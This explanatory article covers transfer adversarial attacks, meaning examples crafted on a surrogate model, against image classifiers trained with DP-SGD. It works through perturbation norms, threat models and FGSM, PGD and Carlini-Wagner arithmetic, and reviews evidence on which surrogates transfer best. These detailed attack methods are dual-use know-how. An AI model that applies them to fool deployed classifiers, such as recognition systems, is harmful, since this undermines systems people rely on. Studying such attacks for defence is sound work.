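# Transfer Attacks from a Surrogate Model against Differentially Private Targets

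## Adversarial examples, surrogates and private training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For example, small changes to the shades of grey in an image of a handwritten 3 can make an image classifier output 8, even though a person would still read it as a 3. Researchers had fooled linear spam filters this way by 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used neural networks' gradients to find such inputs for them, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

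An attacker needs access to a model to follow its gradients, and often doesn't have it. But adversarial examples that fool one model tend to fool others that do the same task. In a transfer attack, the attacker therefore creates examples using a similar model, the surrogate, and applies them unchanged to the model they want to fool, the target.

Differential privacy, which comes from a different line of research, guarantees that adding or removing one training record barely changes the distribution of the trained model, so the model reveals little about any single record. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, according to NIST. The standard way to obtain the guarantee in deep learning is DP-SGD, a training method that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. The resulting model has different weights from one trained without DP-SGD, and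 perhaps different vulnerabilities. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, were to their knowledge the first to measure how well adversarial examples transfer between private and ordinary models.

### How large a change counts as slight

Every experiment fixes a perturbation size r, which is the largest change allowed, and a norm for measuring that change. Without a limit, an attacker could trivially fool a classifier by replacing an image of a 3 with an image of an 8. The two most common norms are L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel, and L2, the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

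In an image of four pixels, with grey values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1. The L-infinity size of that change is 0.1, and its L2 size is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. Another attacker changes only one pixel, by 0.2, which gives a size of 0.2 in both norms. An L2 limit of r = 0.2 allows both changes, while an L-infinity limit of r = 0.1 allows only the first.

The difference between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits used in most of the experiments with private models, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 can produce a change of L2 size 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. An attacker with r = 1 in L2 who spreads the change evenly can change each pixel by less than 0.04. A value of r is therefore meaningless without the norm, and success rates at "r = 0.3" and "r = 1" may come from attacks of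 very different strength.

The customary limits also depend on the dataset. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, used L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 8 is about 0.03 of the range. A change of 0.3 is large, nearly a third of the way from black to white. The justification is that digits are simple shapes and people can still read them.

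Papers on attacks usually write the limit as ε. Papers on privacy use the same letter for the privacy budget, and Boenisch and colleagues use it for both. Below, r is the size of the change and ε is the privacy budget.

### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. Under NIST's definition, the attacker also knows the training data and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker should withstand the others.

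An attacker may instead only be able to submit inputs to the target and read off a label, or a label with confidence scores, as any customer of a cloud service can. NIST calls this black-box access and reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed. White-box attacks and black-box attacks of this sort are both direct attacks, because the attacker adjusts each example according to what the target returns.

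*Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes a pure transfer attack as one in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, has no access to the target's parameters or gradients, and makes no queries to the target while crafting examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the same setting but allows only one surrogate. Much of the appeal is that the target's owner has no series of suspicious queries to notice. But the attacker also cannot test examples on the target while crafting them. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, despite their observed success, come with no guarantee that a given example will work.

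Many papers classify transfer attacks as "black-box". Some attackers query the target first to train the surrogate, then craft adversarial examples using only the surrogate. It is therefore safer to check what the attacker had access to than to rely on the label.

An attacker with no access to the target's weights may still know its architecture, its training data, its training recipe (the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, the privacy settings) or the public base model its owner started from. An attacker is *partly white-box* when they have full access to the surrogate and know some of these facts about the target, but not its trained weights. NIST's term "gray-box" is broader because it includes attackers who know the target's parameters but not its training data, and who therefore don't need a surrogate.

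Boenisch and colleagues compared models that had the same architecture and public training dataset but different privacy settings, which puts their experiments in the partly white-box class. An attacker in this setting knows nearly everything about the target except its weights, so the success rates probably overstate how well an attacker who has to guess these details would do.

Xiao and colleagues use a similar-sounding term, "semi-whitebox", for their main setting, but it means something different. They train a generator, a network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it, which learns partly from the target's loss on each altered image. Once trained, the generator produces new adversarial examples without further access to the target, hence the "semi". *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) uses the term in the same sense. This is still a direct attack, because training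 the generator uses the target's gradients.

Results from Xiao and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 classifier show how much an attack gains from access to the target while its generator is being trained. The generator trained directly against the target fooled it 99.3% of the time. When they trained the generator on a fixed surrogate fitted to the target's outputs, the rate fell to 13.3%. It rose to 81.8% when they kept querying the target and refitting the surrogate as the generator improved.

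### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, not of any particular model that comes out of it. Training has to be random for the definition to make sense: run it twice on the same data and two somewhat different models result. Call the procedure M, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one record is present in one of them and absent from the other. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that brought DP-SGD to deep networks, use the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

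Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including a single record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small additive term δ. Because the definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, the same limit applies to leaving the record out.

Suppose training without a certain patient's scan would produce a model with some telltale property 1% of the time. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so with the scan the probability is at most 2.7% plus δ. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1.1% plus δ. At ε = 5 the factor is 148, so the bound rules out nothing for this event. Smaller values therefore mean more privacy, and the pair (ε, δ) is called the privacy budget. The δ is roughly the probability that the pure ε guarantee fails. Abadi and colleagues want it below one divided by the number of records, which is about 0.000017 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST.

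Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the whole training mechanism, can read the finished weights, and may even control all the training data except the record being protected. An owner can therefore publish the architecture, training recipe and privacy settings without weakening the privacy guarantee, and these are the details a partly white-box attacker is most plausibly able to get. The training records stay confidential, since protecting them is the purpose of private training. If the owner also publishes the weights, an attacker doesn't need a surrogate, so transfer attacks matter for private models whose weights stay on a server.

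Nothing in the inequality mentions altered inputs at prediction time; it concerns records in the training set.

### One step of DP-SGD

Each step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss for each one (the direction of weight change that increases the loss), averages the gradients, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A single unusual example with a very large gradient can dominate that average. The weights can then leak information about that example, which DP-SGD has to prevent.

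DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. It then clips each gradient that is longer than the clip norm C, scaling it down to length C without changing its direction, and leaves shorter gradients as they are. It sums the resulting gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. Finally, it divides the noisy sum by the batch size and updates the weights as usual.

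Here is the arithmetic for a model with two weights and a batch of three examples, at two values of C.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped at C = 1 | Clipped at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−2, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Sum | (1.3, 3.6) | | (−0.1, 0.4) | (−0.5, 1.2) |

With C = 1 and σ = 1.3, the noise has standard deviation 1.3 in each coordinate. If the draw is (0.7, −1.0), the noisy sum is (0.6, −0.6), and dividing by three gives (0.2, −0.2). With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights move by (−0.01, +0.01). Plain SGD on the same batch would have moved them by about (−0.02, −0.06), decreasing the second weight instead of increasing it.

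Clipping alone changed the first coordinate of the sum from +1.3 to −0.1, because it shortened example 1's gradient by four-fifths and example 3's by only half. Clipping therefore changes how much each example counts, so DP-SGD is not equivalent to ordinary training with added noise.

With three examples, the noise obscures the average gradient. Larger batches help because the noise is added once per batch, regardless of batch size, and then divided by the number of examples. Boenisch and colleagues used batches of 250, which reduces the noise at σ = 1.3 and C = 1 to about 0.005 per coordinate. But every coordinate receives noise, so in a model with 10,000 weights the noise vector has a length of about 0.5, while the average of the clipped gradients can be no longer than 1.

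Private training lowers accuracy. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) reports MNIST experiments with these same values of σ and C, in which accuracy on unaltered test images was 96.5%, compared with 99.1% for ordinary training.

### Why C drops out of the privacy budget

Removing example 1 from the batch would change the sum of the unclipped gradients by a vector of length 5. With C = 1, clipping reduces the length of that change to 1, and the noise has standard deviation 1.3. With C = 2, the change has length 2 and the noise has standard deviation 2.6. The ratio of the change to the noise is 1 to σ in both cases. Privacy depends only on this ratio, which measures how well the noise covers one example's contribution, so doubling C does not affect privacy.

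What does count, besides σ, is how often the training procedure consults each record. That depends on the sampling rate q (the batch size divided by the size of the training set) and on the number of steps T. Abadi and colleagues prove that DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ ≥ c · q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a constant and ε is not too large relative to q²T. Solved for ε, this means that twice the noise multiplier halves the budget and four times as many steps double it. C appears nowhere. In their worked case, with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, ε comes to about 1.26. The best earlier method of adding up the privacy loss gives 9.34 for the very same training run, so a published ε also depends on the quality of the bookkeeping.

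*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practitioners' guide, warns that some papers use σ for the standard deviation of the noise, with C already multiplied in, and that using this value in a privacy calculation gives the wrong budget. *Lap2* (2026) likewise describes DP-SGD as doing the privacy accounting first and scaling the noise to C afterwards.

The clipping threshold C still affects the model. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists it among the settings to which DP-SGD's performance is highly sensitive. Boenisch and colleagues varied C from 1 to 10. At σ = 1.3, with batch size and training length fixed, all of those models have the same privacy budget, but the standard deviation of the noise ranges from 1.3 to 13. They also included σ = 0, which is clipping without noise and carries no privacy guarantee. Two targets with the same formal privacy guarantee can therefore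 be quite different models for an attacker, and a claim that "models with ε = 3" resist or succumb to some attack is incomplete without the value of C.

### The question

How often do adversarial examples crafted on a surrogate fool a target trained with DP-SGD, compared with one trained without differential privacy?

Transfer attacks are usually measured by their success rate, which the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) defines as the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. This is a problem for private targets because the rate includes errors that the target would make without an attack. The private model of Tursynbek and colleagues misclassified 3.5% of clean images, so it would start with a higher "success rate" than a model that misclassifies 0.9%. Boenisch and colleagues avoid this by starting only from images that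 the model under attack classifies correctly.

The second half of the question also needs a fair comparison, in which the surrogate and r stay the same and only the target changes from ordinary to private. The answer may depend on whether the surrogate is ordinary or private. An attacker who knows that the target is private has to decide whether to train the surrogate privately as well.

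## How the attacker builds a surrogate and crafts examples on it

An attacker trying to fool a private digit classifier may know anything from just its task to every setting its owner used to train it. The table lists these levels of knowledge from least to most.

| The attacker knows | They build the surrogate by | The target may still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | training any digit classifier on images they collect | architecture, data, recipe, weights |
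| Also the architecture | training that architecture on their own images | data, recipe, weights |
| Also where to find similar data | training it on images from the same kind of source | the exact records, recipe, weights |
| Also the data itself | training it on the target's own training set | recipe, weights |
| Also the full recipe, including σ and C | repeating the whole training run | weights |

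*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) calls transfer attacks the most realistic kind of attack because they require only the training data, which is typically public. When the target is a private model, however, the attacker usually lacks the training data.

Knowing more about the target does not always make the attack more successful. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) crafted examples on a convolutional network (CNN, a common image classifier) trained on MNIST and tried them on two groups of 100 targets. The examples worked 8% of the time on average against CNNs with the same architecture, data and training algorithm. They worked 74% of the time against random forests, which combine many decision trees and shared only the data with the surrogate. Katzir and Elovici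 don't explain why the forests were easier to fool, but each tree compares single pixels with thresholds, and faint changes to a black background may be enough to cross them.

### Why the full recipe does not give the weights

Someone who trains an ordinary model can publish the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Anyone with the same data and code can then recreate the weights almost exactly.

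The owner of a private model would lose the privacy guarantee by revealing the training seed. With the seed known, nothing about the training is random: the dataset D always gives one set of weights, and D′, which lacks one record, gives another. Let S contain only the weights that come from D. Their probability is 1 under D and 0 under D′, so the inequality that defines differential privacy becomes 1 ≤ δ, which is false for any useful δ. The owner may publish the initial weights, which don't depend on the data, but must keep the noise secret. The choice of records for each batch must also stay secret, because the formula for ε is based on the assumption that an observer can't tell which steps used a given record.

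An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the noise used to train the target. With batches of 250, ten passes over MNIST take 2,400 steps, so DP-SGD draws 24 million random numbers for a model with 10,000 weights. An attacker who repeats the training procedure therefore gets a model from the same distribution as the target, but with different weights.

If the attacker has all the training records except one, the privacy guarantee helps them, because it keeps the distribution of their models within a factor of e^ε of the owner's. But for k missing records that factor grows to e^(kε), which is about 22,000 for ten records at ε = 1. The guarantee therefore gives no useful bound for a surrogate trained on merely similar data.

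### How much the random weights matter

Katzir and Elovici also measured how much transfer depends on a surrogate's random initial weights. They trained 102 copies of VGG-19, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, varying only those weights. Two copies served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. From each of 100 test images, they crafted 100 adversarial examples on each surrogate, using matching attack settings so that every example from one surrogate had a counterpart from the other. They then checked how often the two counterparts had the same outcome on a target.

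The outcomes agreed 80% of the time when any wrong label counted as a success, and 82% when the target had to give one particular wrong label. Much of that agreement came from examples that failed regardless of which surrogate was used to craft them. Without the examples that fooled none of the targets, agreement fell to 27% and 14%, respectively.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that without knowing a target's weights, nobody can predict in practice whether a given example will fool it. They argue that attackers who can't risk failing will therefore avoid transfer attacks. They describe, for instance, a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low.

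The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Katzir and Elovici crafted their examples with HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. The resulting examples lie just past the boundary, so a small difference between the surrogate and the target can undo them. An attacker may instead push an example as far past the boundary as r allows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, using CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Their examples fooled four targets whose architectures differed from the surrogate's 71% to 93% of the time. Katzir and Elovici averaged 36% on CIFAR-10, even though their surrogate and target had the same design.

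An attacker with the full recipe and the data could also train a few dozen models as stand-ins for the target and keep only the examples that fool nearly all of them. Those examples would probably fool the real target too, since it comes from the same distribution as the stand-ins. Katzir and Elovici's MNIST results suggest that the choice of image would matter most. Transfer rates had a standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 among all examples. Very few images gave examples that fooled 80% or more of the targets, but an attacker who is free to choose the image may need only one such image.

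This filtering fails if the stand-ins are the wrong kind of model. Examples' success rates against the CNNs and against the random forests had a correlation of only 0.24.

### Crafting an example

The attacks below start from an image x whose correct label is y. They use the surrogate's loss L(x, y), which is small when the surrogate gives the correct label a high probability. They take the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels, written ∇L(x, y), rather than with respect to the weights as in training. The gradient's entry for a pixel is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss.

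The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + r · sign(∇L(x, y)).

Suppose an image has four pixels, the gradient is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02, −0.5) and r = 0.1. FGSM changes the pixels by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The third pixel hardly affects the loss, but it changes as much as the first because an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately. Under an L2 limit, the attacker adds the gradient scaled to length r.

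Small effects add up over many pixels. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has a gradient of size 0.01, changing them all by 0.3 raises the loss by about 0.3 × 784 × 0.01 = 2.35, provided the loss is roughly linear. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, so this increase divides that probability by e^2.35, or about 10.5. If the surrogate originally gave the correct label a probability of 95%, it would then give it about 9%.

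Over such distances the loss usually isn't linear, and one big step can miss. **Projected gradient descent** (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

The Clip operation moves any pixel that is more than r from its original value back to the limit, and keeps all pixels between black and white. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with r = 0.1 and α = 0.04. Three upward steps would bring it to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62, and clipping returns it to 0.60. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step takes it to 0.56.

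PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit. The variant that starts from x itself is called iterative FGSM. The benchmark in *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses r = 16/255, α = 1.6/255 and ten steps, and allows 300 steps for targeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead of raising it for the correct one. Targeted examples transfer less often. With ordinary surrogates and r = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 target 80% of the time when any wrong label counted and 39% when they needed a specific one.

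The **Carlini-Wagner attack**, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017, looks for the smallest change that works instead of the most damaging change within a limit. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + λ · max(Z_y(x′) − Z_other(x′), −κ).

Here Z_y is the surrogate's raw score for the correct label, before conversion to probabilities, and Z_other is the highest score among the wrong labels. If an image of a 3 scores 7 for "3" and its highest wrong score is 4, for "8", the second term is 3λ. The attack can shrink this term by bringing the two scores closer. The weight λ sets how much fooling the surrogate matters relative to keeping the change small, and the attacker tries several values to find one just large enough for the attack to succeed.

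κ is the margin by which the wrong label's score must exceed all others. At κ = 0 the attack stops raising that score once the scores are level, so the example ends up at the surrogate's boundary, much like those of Katzir and Elovici. An attacker who wants the example to transfer sets κ higher and accepts a larger change. Since the attack has no built-in r, its success rate means little unless the experimenter also reports κ and the size of the changes.

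### Examples fitted too closely to the surrogate

Running an attack for more steps makes it stronger on the surrogate but often weaker on other models. In the benchmark of *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, examples crafted on a ResNet-50 fooled that network and three others at the following rates (in %). ViT is a vision transformer, a design quite unlike the convolutional networks in the other columns.

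| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| With momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation | 99.9 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23.8 |

Going from one step to ten doubled the attack's success rate on the surrogate but cut its success rate on VGG-16 by a third. The attack overfits to the surrogate, just as a model overfits when it memorises its training data. The surrogate's gradient combines task-related features that other networks share with features specific to its own weights. With enough steps, the attack exploits the specific features too, and the resulting changes don't work on other networks.

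*Momentum* smooths the path. The attacker keeps a running total of the gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁,
xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

The division scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1, and the decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier steps keep. If the scaled gradient of one pixel is 0.003, then −0.001, then 0.003, iterative FGSM moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running totals are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.005, so the pixel goes up all three times despite the brief reversal, which may be a quirk of the surrogate. Variance tuning extends this method by also using gradients from points around the current image.

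*Input variation* makes the example work on many versions of the image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes several forms. The attacker can randomly resize and pad the image before computing each gradient, shift it by a few pixels, or halve its pixel values repeatedly and combine the gradients of the copies. This removes changes that depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Random resizing makes the example somewhat less successful on the surrogate, but the gain in transfer is much larger. Shifting helps because different networks rely on different regions of an image.

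*Several surrogates* attack the problem directly. With K surrogates, the attacker maximises the average of their losses,

(1/K) · [L₁(x′, y) + … + L_K(x′, y)],

within the limit r. A change that exploits an accident in one network adds little to the average, while a change that hurts all of them adds a lot.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this a theoretical basis by proving an upper limit on how often an example should fail against unseen targets. The limit is low if the example fools the surrogates, if it still fools them when their weights or the image change slightly, and if the surrogates resemble the possible targets. An earlier method from the same group, shown in the last row of the table, looks for examples in a flat region, where the surrogate stays fooled even after a further change designed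 to undo the attack.

Zheng and colleagues point out that standard theorems about generalising from a sample don't apply here, because the target is rarely a random draw from the same distribution as the surrogates. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, for example, may share training data but differ in almost everything else. The exception is an attacker who has a private target's data and full training recipe. Every surrogate they train comes from the same distribution as the target, including the noise, so training more surrogates gives them a larger sample from that distribution.

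None of these methods did much against one of the benchmark's targets, a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the owner attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. The five attacks in the table had success rates between 39.7% and 42.9% on it. Most of those successes were probably mistakes the network would have made without an attack. The most accurate adversarially trained networks in *Defense That Attacks* misclassify about 31% of unaltered ImageNet photographs. To do better against such a target, the attacker may have to change the surrogate.

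### Which surrogate to train

Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates that differed only in how they were trained. The table gives the percentage of PGD examples at r = 8/255 that fooled one target on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The surrogates were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNette.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 target | ImageNette, VGG-16 target |
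|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 28.7 |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 31.3 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial training | 87.8 | 52.1 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.5 | 58.7 |
| Input Jacobian regularisation | 94.1 | 68.5 |
| The last two combined | 98.6 | 76.6 |

In the benchmark above, the training method mattered as much as the attack algorithm. Mixup, a popular method that trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, often improves accuracy but produced a very poor surrogate. More generally, Zhang and colleagues found that the data augmentations that gave the most accurate models gave the worst transfer, so an attacker shouldn't pick a surrogate by its test accuracy alone.

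They explain the results by the surrogate's *smoothness* and by how closely its gradients align with the target's. On a smooth surrogate, the gradient changes little as the image changes, so the direction the attacker follows stays valid over a longer distance. They measure smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around an image.

**Slightly robust surrogates** are smoother than ordinary ones, and their gradients stay nearly as well aligned with the target's. When the attacker trains a surrogate against changes of size r, training tries to remove an extra loss of roughly half the curvature times r². Adversarial training therefore flattens the loss, and more strongly as r grows. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates at many values of r and found that transfer first rose and then fell. Small values brought most of the smoothness. Larger values added little more, while the surrogate's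 gradients kept moving away from those of ordinary targets.

**Flat-minimum surrogates** come from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them. This flatness is a property of the surrogate before any attack begins, whereas Zheng and colleagues seek flatness in the adversarial example. SAM surrogates aligned well with models trained in many other ways. Input Jacobian regularisation penalises the surrogate directly when its scores change quickly with the pixels, and it produced smoother models. SAM usually did better on CIFAR-10 and input regularisation on ImageNette. Combining them beat either one alone in the comparisons above.

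It is less clear how **undertrained surrogates** affect transfer. In the theory that Zhang and colleagues use, a surrogate's errors on clean images weaken the guarantee of transfer, and they trained their CIFAR-10 surrogates for long enough to keep those errors low. But fully converged weights aren't necessarily best. The LGV attack continues training a trained surrogate at a high learning rate, so that its weights keep moving, and crafts examples on the models this produces along the way. Fenaux and colleagues found it to be the strongest of nine attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models, though Zhang and colleagues report that the same procedure can make an already excellent surrogate worse. The evidence favours using a variety of models close to a well-trained one, and gives no general reason to stop training early.

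### Do more robust surrogates attack better?

Two studies from late 2025 seem to disagree about whether more robust surrogates produce examples that transfer better. In *Defense That Attacks*, examples crafted on adversarially trained surrogates transferred to other adversarially trained models much better than examples crafted on ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they withstand direct attacks, and reported that a surrogate's robustness doesn't correlate with how well its examples transfer.

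The designs differ in almost every way. The lower rows show the targets' average error rates, with an ordinary surrogate before the arrow and a robust surrogate after it. For Fenaux and colleagues, the robust surrogate is the one with median robustness.

| | *Defense That Attacks* | Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust models | one training recipe, r = 2/255 | many published defences | many published defences |
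| Size of attack r | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Attacks | one | nine | nine |
| Errors of robust targets | 51.9% → 86.8% | 14.8% → 21.3% | 30.0% → 32.6% |
| Errors of ordinary targets | 67.1% → 73.4% | 77.4% → 26.8% | 57.4% → 32.4% |

The two studies agree that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. They did better in all three columns, although by very different amounts. The gain on ImageNet in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments looks tiny partly because the robust targets misclassified 28.3% of the images without any attack. Robust surrogates raised the average damage above that baseline from 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

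The missing correlation concerns only whether, among defended surrogates, the more robust ones transfer better. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten models, one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each to attack all the other defended CIFAR-10 models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Ten models are too few to settle the question, since a measured correlation of 0.5 among ten points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. And if transfer first rises with robustness and then falls, as Zhang and colleagues found with ordinary targets, the correlation could be near zero even though robustness strongly affects transfer.

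The results really conflict only for ordinary targets. Robust surrogates attacked them slightly better than ordinary surrogates did in *Defense That Attacks*, but far worse in both sets of experiments by Fenaux and colleagues. The work of Zhang and colleagues suggests that the conflicting results may come from how robust the surrogates were. Those in *Defense That Attacks* were trained against changes of only 2/255, which makes them slightly robust. Those used by Fenaux and colleagues came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that tests at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, so they were presumably trained to resist changes of about that size. Such strongly robust surrogates have gradients that differ most from those of ordinary models.

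The size of the attack probably also matters. Fooling a robust surrogate takes a large change, so at a small r many examples may fail even on the surrogate. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette experiments, adversarial training raised the success rate against VGG-16 from 11% to 15% at an attack size of 4/255, and from 62% to 97% at 16/255. Fenaux and colleagues also gave the ordinary surrogates an advantage by using, where possible, the models that each attack's inventors had recommended, while choosing the robust surrogates only by rank. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the disagreement.

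The 86.8% error rate in *Defense That Attacks* should also be read with caution. Its robust surrogates and robust targets were trained with nearly the same recipe, and an attacker could copy that recipe only with the knowledge in the bottom row of the first table. The defended models of Fenaux and colleagues came from many research groups, and transfer between them was much weaker.

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended has to bet. For one of the stronger attacks, a momentum method with variance tuning, Fenaux and colleagues report these error rates on CIFAR-10:

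| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Defended surrogate | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The ordinary surrogate gains 56 points if the target is undefended and loses 14 if it is defended, so it is the better choice unless the attacker is at least 80% sure that the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice as a game in which both sides choose as well as they can. They found that the owner loses at most about one percentage point by revealing whether the model is defended, because an owner who plays well defends it most of the time and the attacker already expects this. The attacker of a private model must similarly choose whether to train the surrogate with DP-SGD, but the better option can't be determined from these figures, since none of the surrogates or targets behind them were chosen for private training.

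## How clipping and noise change a model under direct attack

If a private model misclassifies half of the examples that an attacker transfers to it, the examples may have transferred well, or the model may be so fragile that almost any attack would have worked. Attacking private models directly helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Private digit classifiers under attack

Tursynbek and colleagues trained one small convolutional network on MNIST with SGD and another with DP-SGD (σ = 1.3, C = 1). They reported a privacy budget below ε = 5 at δ = 0.000001 for the private model. They then ran 40 steps of PGD on each model, using its own gradients, and measured the percentage of test images that the model still classified correctly.

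| L-infinity limit r | Ordinary model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.14 | 96.53 |
| 0.1 | 80.44 | 60.89 |
| 0.2 | 10.15 | 4.36 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The models differ most at r = 0.1, where the attack lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points for the ordinary model and 35.6 for the private one. Private training therefore nearly doubled the number of images the attacker could make the model misclassify. At r = 0.3 both models misclassify almost every image, so there is little difference to measure.

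Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated how far each test image lies from the nearest decision boundary. They treat the scores as linear near the image. The L2 distance to a wrong label k is then the correct label's lead divided by the fastest rate at which a change in the pixels can close it:

|Z_y − Z_k| / ‖∇Z_y − ∇Z_k‖₂.

If a model scores "3" at 7 and "8" at 4, and each unit of L2 change to the input can cut that lead by at most 2, then "8" needs a change of at least 1.5 to catch up. The average estimated distance was 1.965 for the ordinary model and 1.654 for the private one, which is 16% lower. In L-infinity, it was 15% lower, at 0.131 compared with 0.154. These estimates use the same gradients as PGD, so they fail in the same cases.

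The largest curvature of the private model's loss around an image, averaged over 100 test images, was also about 100 times that of the ordinary model. Tursynbek and colleagues take this as a sign that the private model's boundaries are more curved, which earlier work had linked to fragility. But the curvature of the loss also depends on how confident the model is. Their networks use ReLU activations, which make the scores piecewise linear, so the loss curves only because the model converts scores into probabilities. With two classes, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This factor is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the curvature can differ 90-fold between two models with the same boundary. The boundary distances are therefore better evidence of fragility than the curvature.

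One of their tests uses no gradients. It runs both models on MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST test set with 31 common corruptions such as fog, rotation and blur. The ordinary model classified 90.7% of these images correctly on average and the private model 74.7%. On images with altered brightness, the figures were 96.7% and 27.6%. Nobody chose these corruptions to fool a model, so the test doesn't measure adversarial robustness, but the results make it less likely that the private model's weakness is an artifact of gradient-based attacks.

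For CIFAR-10, Tursynbek and colleagues used convolutional layers pretrained on the similar dataset CIFAR-100 and trained only the last, fully connected layers. The private model (σ = 1, C = 3) reached 70.1% accuracy on clean images and the ordinary one 81.3%. They considered this gap too large to compare accuracy under attack usefully, so they measured only distance and curvature. The average distance to the boundary was 11.2% smaller for the private model in both norms. They report distances of 0.268 in L-infinity and 0.178 in L2, but probably swapped the labels, since a change's L-infinity size can never exceed its L2 size. Swapping them back doesn't affect the relative drop. The largest curvature was again higher for the private model.

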